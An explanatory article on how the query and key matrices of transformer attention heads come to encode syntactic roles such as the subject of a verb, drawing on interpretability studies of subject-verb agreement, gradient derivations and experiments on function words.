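# How Query and Key Matrices in Transformers Come to Encode Syntactic Roles Through Next-Token Training

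## Queries, keys and grammatical roles

A transformer is a neural network that represents a text as a sequence of vectors, one for each word or piece of a word, and repeatedly updates each vector with information from the others. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and almost all large language models now use some version of it. Attention moves this information between positions. In each unit of attention, called an attention head, two learned matrices, the query matrix and the key matrix, determine how much information each position receives from each of the others.

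Some attention heads behave as though they followed grammar, attending to a verb's subject when the model is about to predict the verb. Vaswani and colleagues noticed that many of their model's heads seemed to reflect sentence structure. Programmers don't build this behavior in, and a language model learns only to predict words, from text without grammatical labels. This raises the questions of how learning to predict words could lead the query and key matrices to encode a role such as "subject", and what would count as finding it there.

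### Subjects, objects and governors

A word's syntactic role is its function in its clause. In "The keys to the cabinet open the door", "keys" is the subject of "open" and "door" is its object. Dependency grammar describes the whole sentence through labeled links like these, called dependency relations. Each one joins a word to its governor, the word it depends on. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give a textbook introduction in *Dependency Parsing*.

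| Word | Governor | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| The | keys | determiner |
| keys | open | subject |
| to | cabinet | preposition marking a noun |
| the | cabinet | determiner |
| cabinet | keys | modifier of a noun |
| open | none | root |
| the | door | determiner |
| door | open | object |

Only the root lacks a governor, and a single path leads from the root to every other word, so the links form a tree.

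A word's grammatical role is distinct from its position and its meaning. English subjects usually come before their verbs, but Jurafsky and Martin point out that position does not determine the role even in English, and word order is much freer in languages such as Czech. The subject is also not always the doer. In "Dole was defeated by Clinton", the subject is "Dole", according to *nsubj*, the entry on subjects in Universal Dependencies, an annotation scheme for more than 100 languages.

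In number agreement, a verb's form matches its singular or plural subject, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". Agreement usually links the same two words as the subject relation, but not when the verb is "be". In "The keys to the cabinet are rusty", "are" agrees with "keys", but Universal Dependencies makes "keys" depend on "rusty". A study of agreement and a study of dependency relations can therefore look for different links in the same sentence.

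Researchers grade a method that guesses governors by its attachment score, the share of words for which it picks the right governor, regardless of the relation's label. The score needs to be compared with a baseline, because a rule that always picks the next word to the right gets three of the seven governors in the table (those of the three determiners) without using any grammar. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) reports that the same rule scores 26.3% on newspaper text.

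Linguists often call the governor the "head" of its dependent, a usage unrelated to attention heads. Clark and colleagues need both senses in one article, so some of their sentences describe a head attending from a word to its head. Using the term "governor" avoids this confusion.

### An attention head at work

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) examines subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1b, an openly released language model. It uses pairs such as "The keys to the cabinet", which calls for "are", and "The key to the cabinet", which calls for "is". The model has to detect the subject's number, carry it to the prediction position, which is the last word before the verb ("cabinet"), and favor the right verb form there. Attention carries the number between the two positions. In the first phrase, "cabinet" is also a distractor, because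 it is closer to the verb than the subject is and has the wrong number.

Pythia-1b keeps 2,048 numbers at each position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. It begins as a stored vector for the token (a word or piece of a word), and every layer reads from it and adds its results back. Each of Pythia-1b's 16 layers has eight attention heads, which work in parallel, each with matrices of its own. Write x_i for the vector at position i. Leaving aside normalization and bias terms, an attention head computes three shorter vectors from it, of 256 numbers each in Pythia-1b:

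q_i = W_Q x_i,  k_i = W_K x_i,  v_i = W_V x_i

The query q_i stands for what position i looks for, the key k_i for what it can be found by, and the value v_i for what it passes on when another position attends to it. The attention score of position i on position j is the dot product of a query and a key, scaled by the length d of those vectors:

s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d

Vaswani and colleagues scale the dot product because large differences between scores leave the next step, the softmax, with almost no gradient for learning. If the components of the two vectors are independent with variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so with d = 256 its typical size is 16. Two positions whose scores differed by 16 would receive attention in a ratio of about nine million to one. Dividing by √256 brings the typical size back to 1.

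The softmax turns scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one:

a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_m exp(s_im)

Suppose the scores from "cabinet" are 3 for "keys", 1 for "cabinet" and 0 for each of the other three words. The weight is then about 78% on "keys", 11% on "cabinet" and 4% on each of the others. If the score for "cabinet" rose to 3, the weight on "keys" would fall to about 47% even though its own score had not changed, because each weight depends on the scores of all five words.

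In a model that predicts the next word, the sum must leave out positions after i, or the model could copy the answer from its input. A causal mask excludes those positions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes the mask as a matrix added to the scores. Later positions get minus infinity, whose exponential is zero, so each row of weights is a probability distribution over the current and earlier positions. "Keys" can therefore never use information from the verb that follows it, and any attention link between an English verb and its preceding subject must run from the verb back to the subject.

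Finally, the attention head averages the values with these weights, r_i = Σ_j a_ij v_j, multiplies the result by an output matrix W_O, and adds it to the residual stream at i. With the weights above, "cabinet" mostly receives the value of "keys". If that value encodes plurality, later layers can use it to raise the probability of "are".

Elhage and colleagues stress that the query and key matrices determine where an attention head reads, while the output-value matrix W_OV = W_O W_V separately determines what it moves. In models slightly larger than those they analyzed, they often saw attention heads that copy some mixture of gender, plurality and tense from nearby words. The value side of such a head handles grammatical information, but its query-key side might still find the source word by a cue as crude as distance.

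### The query-key matrix as a table

Putting the definitions of query and key into the score gives

s_ij = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j / √d,  with W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

The query and key matrices act on content only through this product. *The underlying structures of self-attention* (Saponati, Sager and colleagues, 2025) bases its analysis on this point, though it writes vectors as rows, so the product appears there as W_q W_kᵀ. Multiplying W_Q by any invertible matrix A and W_K by the transposed inverse of A leaves every score above unchanged. It therefore makes little sense to look for a role such as "subject" in the key matrix alone; if the role is encoded anywhere, it is in the product.

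Mathematicians call such a function a bilinear form because it is linear in each of its two vectors. In Pythia-1b, W_QK is a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix with a rank of at most 256, so one attention head can respond to only a small part of what the residual stream contains. The form is also directed, meaning that swapping x_i and x_j generally changes the score. This asymmetry is necessary for a head to attend from verbs to subjects without also attending from subjects to verbs.

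Linearity is what allows us to read the matrix as a table. Suppose that the residual stream is a sum of features, directions f_m that stand for properties such as "noun" or "a verb may come next". If feature m is present at position i with strength a_m, and feature n at position j with strength b_n, then

s_ij = Σ_m Σ_n a_m b_n G_mn / √d,  with G_mn = f_mᵀ W_QK f_n

Each entry of G shows how much a property at the querying position and a property at the other position together raise or lower the score. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, computed such a table for small attention heads trained on an artificial retrieval task, using features they chose. When the attention head had enough dimensions, the large entries lay on the diagonal, meaning that each component of a feature matched mainly its own counterpart.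 With too few dimensions, the features had to share directions, and large entries also appeared off the diagonal. Real attention heads may well have too few dimensions for their features, which would make their tables hard to read. Lee and colleagues add that the researcher defines the features, and the model may not divide information in the same way.

The method gives readable results in a commercial model. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a passage that mentions Aunt Sally and ends at a second "Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". At the second "Aunt", the scores of the relevant attention heads came largely from features that matched names in general and names of aunts and uncles specifically. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature from the keys at "Sally",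 the model offered generic aunts' names instead. In another case, where the model had to supply the opposite of the French word "petit", one of the key-side features was "adjective". Word class is closer to grammar, but a word keeps its class whether it serves as subject or object. The decomposition also explains only attention scores, not the final weights, which depend on how each score compares with the others in the softmax.

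### Layers, feed-forward blocks and position

In the first layer, the vector at "keys" is the stored vector for that token, perhaps with a position vector added. Apart from position, it is the same in "The keys open the door" as in "She lost the keys". A first-layer key can therefore mark the word as a plural noun, but it cannot mark it as a subject in one sentence and an object in the other. A key can do that only in a later layer, after earlier layers have added information about the context to the residual stream. The query and key matrices that match tokens by role are therefore only the last stage of a longer computation.

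Feed-forward blocks sit between attention layers and apply two linear maps, with a nonlinear function between them, to each position separately. They therefore don't move information between words, but they can compute new features from those already present at a position. In Pythia-1b, Yao and colleagues found neurons in these blocks that respond strongly to plural subjects and so strengthen the signal for grammatical number before attention uses it.

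Attention alone also ignores word order, so designers have to supply position separately. *On attention heads and bilinear forms* (O'Desky, 2026) compares three ways to do this. The original transformer adds a position vector to each token's vector and uses the same bilinear form at every distance. Rotary encoding, now common, rotates the query by an angle that grows with the distance to the key, so each distance in effect has its own query-key matrix. A third scheme, ALiBi, subtracts a penalty proportional to the distance. Under all three, an attention head can favor a word partly for its position, so a preference for a position can be mistaken for a preference for a grammatical role.

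### Next-token and masked training

After the last layer, one more matrix and a softmax over the vocabulary turn the vector at each position into probabilities for the next token. Training minimizes the cross-entropy loss

L = −Σ_i log p(t_i | t_1, …, t_(i−1))

If the next token is "are" and the model gave it a probability of 20%, that token adds 1.61 to the loss; at 40% it adds 0.92. The loss has no term for subjects or verbs, so the query and key matrices can learn about them only through its gradient.

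BERT, the model used in much of the early work on attention and syntax, learned through masked training, in which the model fills in hidden tokens in a passage using the words on both sides. It also learned to judge whether one stretch of text followed another. Saponati and colleagues write the masked and next-token losses with the same formula and change only which tokens may serve as context.

BERT has no causal mask, so a subject can attend forward to its verb, and a masked verb has its own position from which the model can compute a query. A next-token model predicts the verb from the position of the preceding word, so the query used to find the subject must be computed there. Saponati and colleagues found that W_QK is markedly more symmetric in models with two-sided context than in next-token models. Results from BERT are therefore evidence of what attention can learn, but weaker evidence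 of what it learns through next-token training.

### Four claims about one attention head

An attention head might put most of its weight on "keys" when it processes "cabinet". Some people draw much stronger conclusions than others from this kind of observation.

The weakest claim is that attention weights coincide with a grammatical relation. Researchers can test it by comparing the weights with parsed sentences. Clark and colleagues did this for BERT, taking the word that each word attends to most as a guess at its governor or dependent. The running example is ambiguous even for this claim, because "keys" is both the subject of the coming verb and the governor of "cabinet", so attention from "cabinet" to "keys" fits either relation. The longer phrase "The keys to the cabinet in the hall" separates the two, because "hall" depends on "cabinet" while the coming verb still agrees with "keys".

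Testing the stronger claim that the model's prediction depends on an attention head requires an intervention. Yao and colleagues replace a head's output with its average over many sentences and measure how much the preference for the correct verb shrinks. They also swap in the output from a matching sentence with the opposite grammatical number and measure how much the prediction changes to match. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) uses swaps to locate the heads that matter and separately analyzes where they attend. Both kinds of evidence are needed because a head may attend to the subject without affecting the verb, and the subject's number may reach the verb through another word. Yao and colleagues found that neurons at the preposition also carry some of the agreement signal.

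Even if both claims hold, we still don't know what the query-key match responds to. For example, two hypothetical attention heads could both add 1 to the score for a noun, but one could add a further 2 if the noun is a subject, and the other a further 2 if it is plural.

| Score given to | Attention head that favors subjects | Attention head that favors plurals |
|---|---|---|
| "keys" in "The keys to the cabinet" | 3 | 3 |
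| "cabinet" in "The keys to the cabinet" | 1 | 1 |
| "key" in "The key to the cabinets" | 3 | 1 |
| "cabinets" in "The key to the cabinets" | 1 | 3 |

On the first phrase, they can't be told apart by their weights or by any intervention that leaves the words unchanged. Only the second phrase shows that one of them has nothing to do with subjects. Real alternatives to "subject" include the first noun, the noun at a certain distance, and the noun that most often occurs with the verb.

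The most ambitious claim is that these matches between queries and keys amount to a grammar. For that to be true, a role such as subject would have to work across different constructions, unfamiliar words, long distances and nested clauses, and the links between words would have to form a consistent structure. In a dependency tree, each word has at most one governor and the sentence has one root. Softmax requires only that the attention weights from each position sum to one, so they can spread over several words or, in a model without a causal mask, form a cycle. Any tree structure in the links would have to come from training.

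## Why predicting the next word rewards looking back at the subject

In a next-token model, "the verb attends to its subject" can mean two things. In "The keys to the cabinet are rusty", the model predicts "are" at the position of "cabinet", where attention to "keys" can help it get the verb right. Once "are" is in the input, its own position may also attend to "keys". That attention comes too late to affect the prediction of "are", but it can help predict "rusty" and later words.

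Getting the verb right directly rewards only the lookup before the verb. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, offer a way to make this exact. They pick the vector at one position and layer and sort the training signal by its route. The direct part runs from the prediction of the very next token through that vector. The pre-cached part runs from later predictions, and reaches the vector because later positions attend to it. The shared part bypasses the vector altogether, but can still change how the model computes it, because every position uses the same matrices. The three parts add up to the full gradient. For the loss on "are", the route depends on the position:

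| Position | Token to predict there | Route of the signal from the loss on "are" |
|---|---|---|
| "keys" | "to" | pre-cached, because "cabinet" can attend to "keys" |
| "cabinet" | "are" | direct |
| "are" | "rusty" | shared only, because the prediction came before this position |

Because both lookups use the same matrices, a query-key match that develops for one may also appear in the other, but this is not guaranteed.

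In a model trained on masked words, such as BERT, both lookups can start from the verb's own position, so the training does not separate them in this way. In GPT-2 or Pythia, attention from the verb's position can't explain how the model chose the verb.

### What the subject helps to predict

The probability of "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" is a product of three probabilities:

p("are") = p(verb next) × p(present-tense "be" | verb next) × p("are" | present-tense "be")

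Suppose these are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9. The loss is then 1.20 + 0.92 + 0.11 = 2.23. The subject's number matters for the last term. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, found that 32% of the subjects of present-tense verbs in their Wikipedia corpus were plural. A model that relied only on this average would give the plural form a probability of 0.32, and the last term would be 1.14 instead of 0.11.

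In English, looking back at the subject's number helps predict the verb's form only in some cases. "The key opens" differs from "the keys open", but "opened" and "will open" are the same for both, and "I" and "you" take the same verb form as a plural except with "be". Where the forms differ, models do carry the subject's number forward. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) describes an attention head in Google's Gemma 2B that does this in both English and Spanish.

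The middle term depends on the subject's meaning, which affects which verbs are likely to follow. Verbs such as "open", "fit" and "go missing" suit keys, while "stand" and "hold" suit cabinets. Looking back at the subject therefore helps prediction in any tense, even in languages whose verbs never change with the subject. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* can include such languages because its measure doesn't require a contrast between two verb forms.

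The subject remains useful after the verb. Linzen (2018), in *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?*, gives the example "The manager that the architects like doubted himself". To predict "himself" rather than "themselves", a model needs the number of "manager", and it makes this prediction at the verb "doubted". The pronoun therefore gives looking back from the verb to the subject its own direct training signal.

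Timkey and Linzen (2023), in *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference in Human Sentence Processing*, studied this later lookup in 15 recurrent networks, an older design that reads word by word and keeps a running state. Each network had one attention head that could attend only to earlier words. Across about 17,000 subject-verb pairs, the verb's largest attention weight was on its subject more often than chance. They suggest that the subject may be the best thing to retrieve for predicting what follows the verb. Ten of the networks also learned to label words with grammatical categories, and these attended to the subject more often than the five that learned only to predict words.

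### What the query must already contain

When the model is about to predict a verb, it computes the query from the vector at the last word so far, and that word gives little indication that the query should look for a subject. It is a noun in "The keys to the cabinet", an adverb in "The drawer with the handle really" and another clause's verb in "The farmer that the parents love". In all three, a verb is due and an earlier subject still lacks one. The query has to encode both facts to find the subject in every case, and since the word itself doesn't supply them, earlier layers must. This problem largely disappears after the verb, because a token such as "are" is already recognizable as a verb.

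The next word may also not be a verb. "The keys to the cabinet" could continue with "in", "that" or "and", and the model computes how much to attend to the subject before it receives the next word. Its prediction of the verb's form affects the loss only when the next word is a verb.

A single word can change which noun the next verb agrees with. The verb agrees with "toys" after "The toys of the boy" but with "boy" after "The toys that the boy". Linzen and colleagues tested such pairs on a recurrent network they had trained to predict only whether the coming verb would be singular or plural. It made no errors on 40 phrases with a preposition and three errors on 40 phrases with "that". One of its 50 units tracked the grammatical number of the first noun, reset at "that", and then tracked the number of the second noun.

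A transformer must make the same distinction, and the causal mask limits where it can arise. "Toys" has only "The" before it in both phrases, so its key is identical in both. That key can mark "toys" as a possible subject, but not as the subject of the next verb. The difference has to come from the query or key at "boy", or from the word before it.

The query before the verb also cannot specify a plural noun, because the subject's number is the information it is used to retrieve. After the verb, number and meaning can both serve as cues, but they can also direct attention to the wrong noun. Timkey and Linzen gave their networks phrases such as "The drawer with the handles really open", where the verb matches the wrong noun in number, and "The drawer with the knife really cuts", where it matches the wrong noun in meaning. In both cases, attention shifted from the subject toward the other noun.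 Even without such a match, the subject received only 53 to 56% of the attention that went to the two nouns. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, they found one attention head that shifted toward the wrong noun when it matched in number but not when it matched in meaning, and another with the opposite pattern.

Networks choose a verb's form more accurately when they are told that a verb is next, which shows some of the difficulty of next-word prediction. Linzen and colleagues trained one network to predict only the verb's number, and it erred on 0.83% of verbs. A network of the same size trained on ordinary next-word prediction chose the wrong form for 6.78%. The comparison isn't clean, since the second network also had to spread its capacity over 10,000 possible words. Linzen and colleagues concluded that next-word prediction was not enough to learn such dependencies, but later work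 on transformers disproved this. Yao and colleagues found that Pythia-1b chose correctly for both phrases in 94.8% of their test pairs, all of which had a distractor before the verb.

Some agreement tests don't require the model to look back at the subject. In the simplest prompts in *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (Africa, 2025), the model reads "Alice" and has to continue with "walks". It predicts the verb from the position of the subject itself, where the subject's number is already available. With "Alice and Bob", the model needs information from before the last word.

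### How the subject becomes findable

The other side of the match is the key vector at "keys". At that position the model has to predict "to", and knowing that "keys" is plural hardly helps. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) describes two ways a position can still come to hold information that later positions need. In pre-caching, losses at later positions train the model to compute features at the current position that don't help predict the next token. With breadcrumbs, the features that help predict the next token also happen to be useful later. For example, if "keys" looks like the start of a subject, that already helps predict whether a preposition or a verb comes next.

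To separate the two, Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 without letting the loss at one position change the vectors at earlier positions, which they call myopic training. The loss was 3.40, compared with 3.28 under normal training and 5.33 when the model couldn't use earlier words at all. Most of the benefit of looking back therefore remained without pre-caching, though pre-caching became more important in larger models, up to the 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia.

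Rofin and colleagues asked the same question about grammar. They trained four-layer transformers on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and used linear probes to read each word's class and dependency relation from its vector. The probes worked about as well after myopic training as after normal training, and the direct signal contributed more to these features than the pre-cached signal did. In simple text, learning to predict the word after "keys" may be enough for a model to encode something like the subject role in the vector for "keys".

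The evidence is limited because a probe can show that information is present but not that any key uses it. Myopic training also raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29 in Rofin and colleagues' experiment, a much larger gap than Wu and colleagues found, possibly because their methods differ. Wu and colleagues still let later losses train the key and value matrices. Rofin and colleagues describe cutting the signal after the model has computed the keys and values, so later losses cannot train those matrices to help the model find earlier words.

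### How often the nearest noun misleads

A model could often get the verb right without finding the subject, by agreeing with the nearest noun. Linzen and colleagues built a Wikipedia corpus of about 1.35 million present-tense verbs with their subjects. In about 226,000 cases, or one in six, at least one other noun stands between the two. Linzen reports that 95% of all cases have no intervening noun that differs in number from the subject, and that only 0.25% have three or more such nouns. So roughly three in ten of the cases with an intervening noun have at least one that differs in number.

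These cases barely affect the average loss. Suppose a model gives 90% probability to the verb form that agrees with the nearest noun. When that noun has the wrong number, the correct form gets 10%, and the loss on the verb form is 2.30 instead of 0.11. This happens for about 5% of agreeing verbs, so it adds about 0.11 to the average loss per agreeing verb. If one token in 30 is such a verb, it adds less than 0.004 per token, about a thousandth of GPT-2's total loss in the experiment by Wu and colleagues.

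Sentences in which the subject and the nearest noun differ in number matter for learning because the two nouns call for different verb forms. In "The keys to the drawers are", both nouns call for "are", so the verb form gives the model no reason to prefer one over the other. The error signal is also larger when the model is confidently wrong. For a choice between two forms, it is proportional to the probability given to the wrong one. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.9 to the form that matches the nearest noun, and that form is wrong in 5% of sentences. The signal would be proportional to 0.9 in those sentences and 0.1 in the rest, so the 5% would supply about a third of the total.

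Linzen and colleagues trained a network to predict verb number using only clauses with a noun between the subject and the verb. Errors on clauses where one intervening noun differed in number from the subject fell from 4.1% to 3.0%, although the network had seen far fewer examples. The same change slightly increased errors when the task was to judge whether whole sentences were grammatical, so the benefit isn't general.

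Subject-verb agreement has so little effect on average prediction accuracy that a language model can be better overall but worse at agreement. Linzen cites a 2018 comparison in which an attention-only network predicted the average word better than a recurrent one, but made three times as many agreement errors when four nouns of the opposite number came between the subject and the verb. Distance by itself is less of a problem. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021) reports that a prepositional phrase between subject and verb weakened GPT-2's preference for the correct verb form, while an equally long string of adverbs had little effect.

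### Word order, endings and meaning

Word order is one of several cues in plain text to which noun is the subject. In English, the subject usually comes before the verb and the object after it, so the object usually hasn't appeared yet when the model predicts the verb. The model therefore mostly has to tell the subject apart from nouns inside the subject's modifiers. In a language that puts the object before the verb, it also has to tell the subject apart from the object.

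Linzen and colleagues gave a network only the nouns of each sentence, in order, and it predicted the verb's number correctly about 95% of the time. It did badly on the informative cases, where the last noun before the verb had the opposite number from the subject. It was wrong on 40 to 46% of these, compared with about 6% for the network that saw every word. With four such nouns, the nouns-only network's error rate reached 84%.

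Noun endings mark number in English and can directly mark syntactic role in languages such as Russian. Where a Russian noun's ending is unambiguous, even a first-layer key could distinguish subject from object, which is impossible for an English noun such as "keys". But a model can learn whether a noun is singular or plural without seeing its ending. Linzen and colleagues trained a network that read each word as an arbitrary symbol, without its letters, and its word vectors still separated singular from plural nouns almost perfectly. The network learned this distinction from the verbs that went with the nouns.

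Meaning is a strong cue to which noun is the doer. Mahowald, Diachek and colleagues (2022), in *Experimentally measuring the redundancy of grammatical cues in transitive clauses*, took a verb, its subject and its object from real sentences, removed the endings, shuffled the order and asked people which noun was the doer. English speakers were right about 89% of the time and Russian speakers about 87%. A neural network reached a median of 87% on a similar task in 30 languages, though it saw the words with their endings. The researchers conclude that grammatical cues are necessary in at most 10 to 15% of such clauses, but they left out clauses with pronouns.

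Meaning can help a model pick the right noun before it has learned any grammar, but it also lets the model do without grammar. In Linzen's example "The dogs playing in the neighborhood park bark", neither neighborhoods nor parks bark, so a model could find the subject by plausibility. This cue is weaker for a model that has yet to predict the verb than it was for the people in the experiment, who could see the verb. Linzen also describes a test that replaces the content words to make nonsense such as "The ideas rowing in the lamp economy". Recurrent networks did worse on these sentences, but better than they would have if they had relied only on meaning and familiar word sequences.

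### Function words

The noun-only network received no function words, which are short grammatical words such as "the", "of", "that" and "is". In "The keys to the cabinet", "to" shows that "cabinet" belongs to a modifier. Leaving such a word out makes the subject harder to find. Linzen and colleagues trained a network on verb number and tested it on sentences with a distractor inside a relative clause. It erred in 9.9% of cases when a word such as "that" introduced the clause, and in 25% when no such word did.

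In *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning*, Yang, Getz and Wilcox (2026) tested what makes these words useful. Researchers on child language had proposed three properties: function words are frequent, they go with particular structures, and they stand at the edges of phrases. Yang and colleagues found all three in the Universal Dependencies collections for 186 languages. Function words made up a small part of the vocabulary but a disproportionately large share of the running text. Their neighbors in the dependency tree varied less, as measured by entropy, than those of content words such as nouns and verbs. The median share at a phrase boundary was 95% for function words and 58% for content words, and the lowest share for function words was 55%, in Korean. The boundary figures are approximate because the collections don't mark phrases and the rules for recovering them rest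 partly on English. The analysis also counts only separate words, although a language such as Turkish puts much of the same information into endings.

For the training experiments, Yang and colleagues used about 76 million words of English Wikipedia and a list of 116 function words. They made six altered versions of the text and trained GPT-2 Small from scratch three times on each version and on the original. They then tested the models on BLiMP, a set of pairs of minimally different sentences, only one of which is grammatical. A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing yields 50%. They altered the test sentences in the same ways as the training text and dropped categories that depended on a function word.

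| Function words in the training text | "a dog is happily chasing another dog in the garden" becomes | All tests (%) | Subject-verb agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | unchanged | 72.7 | 68.5 |
| One per word class, five in all | "the dog will happily chasing the dog at the garden" | 70.9 | 58.9 |
| Ten invented words for each original | "thi dog wist happily chasing que dog ap tho garden" | 69.7 | 65.6 |
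| Moved next to their governors | "a dog happily is chasing another dog the in garden" | 69.7 | 67.1 |
| Chosen by the following word | "by dog in happily chasing by dog at will garden" | 67.4 | 56.2 |
| Chosen at random | "by dog in happily chasing at dog by will garden" | 67.0 | 56.0 |
| Removed | "dog happily chasing dog garden" | 60.7 | 54.0 |

Natural text gave the best overall score, and every alteration except the five-word version lowered it significantly. Breaking the link between function words and structures hurt performance more than changing the number or position of function words. Yang and colleagues conclude that function words must be frequent enough to be reliable and varied enough to be informative. Simple word-sequence statistics cannot account for the differences, because a model that used only the four preceding words scored between 53% and 56% on every version.

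The agreement scores are harder to interpret. They fell by only one to three points when Yang and colleagues moved or multiplied the function words, but by roughly 10 to 15 when they merged, scrambled or removed them. Those last changes also destroy examples of agreement, because once "is" and "are" have both become "will", or random words, only ordinary verbs such as "opens" still match the subject. The models may have had less evidence that verbs agree at all, rather than fewer clues about which noun is the subject. Two versions were also hard to learn as languages. The models had to pick a sentence of their own training language out of seven, and those trained with random function words succeeded 16% of the time and those with invented ones 6%, against 97% for natural text.

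For each word, Yang and colleagues also identified the other word with the strongest attention link to it, then found the attention head whose links most often involved function words in each BLiMP category. After training on natural text, a few heads, mainly in layers 3 and 4, led in most categories. After training on other versions of the text, the leading role was usually spread over more heads. The entropy of the distribution of leading heads averaged 2.74 bits for natural text and 4.02 when function words had moved away from phrase boundaries. But the three natural-text runs varied widely, at 2.05, 2.47 and 3.71 bits, and natural text was the most concentrated of the six versions with function words in only one run. These heads link words to function words, not verbs to subjects. They could supply the information that "cabinet" follows a preposition, which a later query or key might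 use.

Finally, Yang and colleagues deleted function words at test time. This lowered every model's accuracy, most for models trained on natural text and least for those trained on scrambled function words. Blocking attention to and from the function words while leaving them in place lowered accuracy less, and the effect varied between runs. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the positions that function words occupy. The deletion test probably overstates their importance, because a model trained on normal English has seen little text without them and might do badly on it for that reason alone.

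## How one training step changes the query and key matrices

Suppose a model gives "are" too little probability after "The keys to the cabinet". A training step slightly changes every matrix that contributed to this error, including W_Q and W_K. Backpropagation finds these changes by applying the chain rule backward from the loss to the attention head's output, then to its scores, and then to the two matrices. *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) derives each step for a single attention head. Its formulas show which properties of words a query-key match can come to reflect through prediction errors, although they contain nothing about grammar.

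### From the prediction error to the attention scores

Write u_i for the gradient of the loss with respect to the attention head's output at position i, r_i = Σ_j a_ij v_j. This vector points in the direction that would raise the loss fastest, so moving the output along −u_i would improve the prediction. If the output matrix led straight to the logits, the numbers that the final softmax turns into probabilities, then

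u_i = W_Oᵀ (p_i − y_i)

where p_i lists the predicted probabilities and y_i has a 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other. In a deeper model, u_i also reflects the later layers and the losses at later positions, but the remaining steps stay the same.

Because r_i depends linearly on each attention weight, the effect of a weight on the loss is a dot product:

∂L/∂a_ij = u_i · v_j = b_ij

A negative b_ij means that more attention to position j would lower the loss. But no weight can change alone, since the weights sum to one. Raising the score of position k changes the weight of position j by

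∂a_ij/∂s_ik = a_ij (δ_jk − a_ik)

where δ_jk is 1 if j and k are the same position and 0 otherwise. Position k gains weight, and every other position loses some in proportion to what it had. Adding up the effects on the loss gives

∂L/∂s_ik = Σ_j b_ij a_ij (δ_jk − a_ik) = a_ik (b_ik − b̄_i),  with b̄_i = Σ_j a_ij b_ij

Because gradient descent moves against the gradient, a score rises when the value at that position would reduce the loss more than the current average does. *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* (2025) describes the same rule, and *Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that it has the form of a reinforcement learning update, which makes an action more likely if its reward is above average.

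Because each position is compared with the average, the gradients over all positions sum to zero, and a useful position can lose score if others are more useful. The factor a_ik slows learning about any position that receives little attention, however useful its value would be. The scores stop changing once every position that receives attention is equally useful, even if the prediction is still poor.

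### From the scores to the query-key matrix

The score s_ij = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j / √d is linear in W_QK, and its derivative is x_i x_jᵀ / √d. This outer product is a matrix whose entry in row m and column n is the m-th component of x_i times the n-th component of x_j. It has rank one, which means that all its rows are multiples of a single row. The gradient for the query-key matrix is a weighted sum of such matrices:

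G = (1/√d) Σ_i Σ_j a_ij (b_ij − b̄_i) x_i x_jᵀ

If training changed W_QK directly, a step with learning rate η would subtract ηG from it. For each pair of positions whose score should rise, this would add a multiple of x_i x_jᵀ to the matrix.

That change also affects pairs of words that were not in the sentence. Adding c x_i x_jᵀ raises the score between any two vectors x and y by c (x · x_i)(x_j · y)/√d. Suppose the vector for "drawer" overlaps half as much with the vector for "cabinet" as "cabinet" does with itself, and the same holds for "toys" and "keys". An update that raises the score from "cabinet" to "keys" then raises the score from "drawer" to "toys" by a quarter as much. Sentences about different objects can therefore strengthen the same query-key match, as long as the objects' vectors share directions.

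Saponati and colleagues also describe the update as a sum of outer products, but they leave the softmax out of their derivation. Their coefficients therefore lack the comparison with the average, which determines what each sentence contributes. Grouping all the terms for one query shows why:

Σ_j a_ij (b_ij − b̄_i) x_j = Σ_j a_ij b_ij (x_j − x̄_i),  with x̄_i = Σ_j a_ij x_j

The right-hand side is the covariance between b and the word vectors, with the attention weights as probabilities. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) derives this form for a query-key matrix that starts at zero, where attention is uniform. Each query therefore contributes the outer product of its own vector and a contrast between the word vectors at helpful and unhelpful positions. Any property that tends to accompany helpful values becomes part of that contrast, whether or not it is a syntactic role.

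### Why each matrix learns through the other

Transformers store W_Q and W_K separately, so training never applies G directly. Since W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K, the chain rule gives

∂L/∂W_Q = W_K Gᵀ,  ∂L/∂W_K = W_Q G

Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models*, state this rule for the output and value matrices and extend the argument to queries and keys. Written out in terms of individual positions, the gradient for W_Q is

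W_K Gᵀ = (1/√d) Σ_i Σ_j a_ij (b_ij − b̄_i) k_j x_iᵀ

This expression contains the key k_j in place of the full vector x_j that appears in G. A training step moves the query at "cabinet" toward the keys of helpful positions and away from the keys of unhelpful ones. In the same step, the update to W_K moves the key at "keys" toward the queries for which the value at "keys" is helpful.

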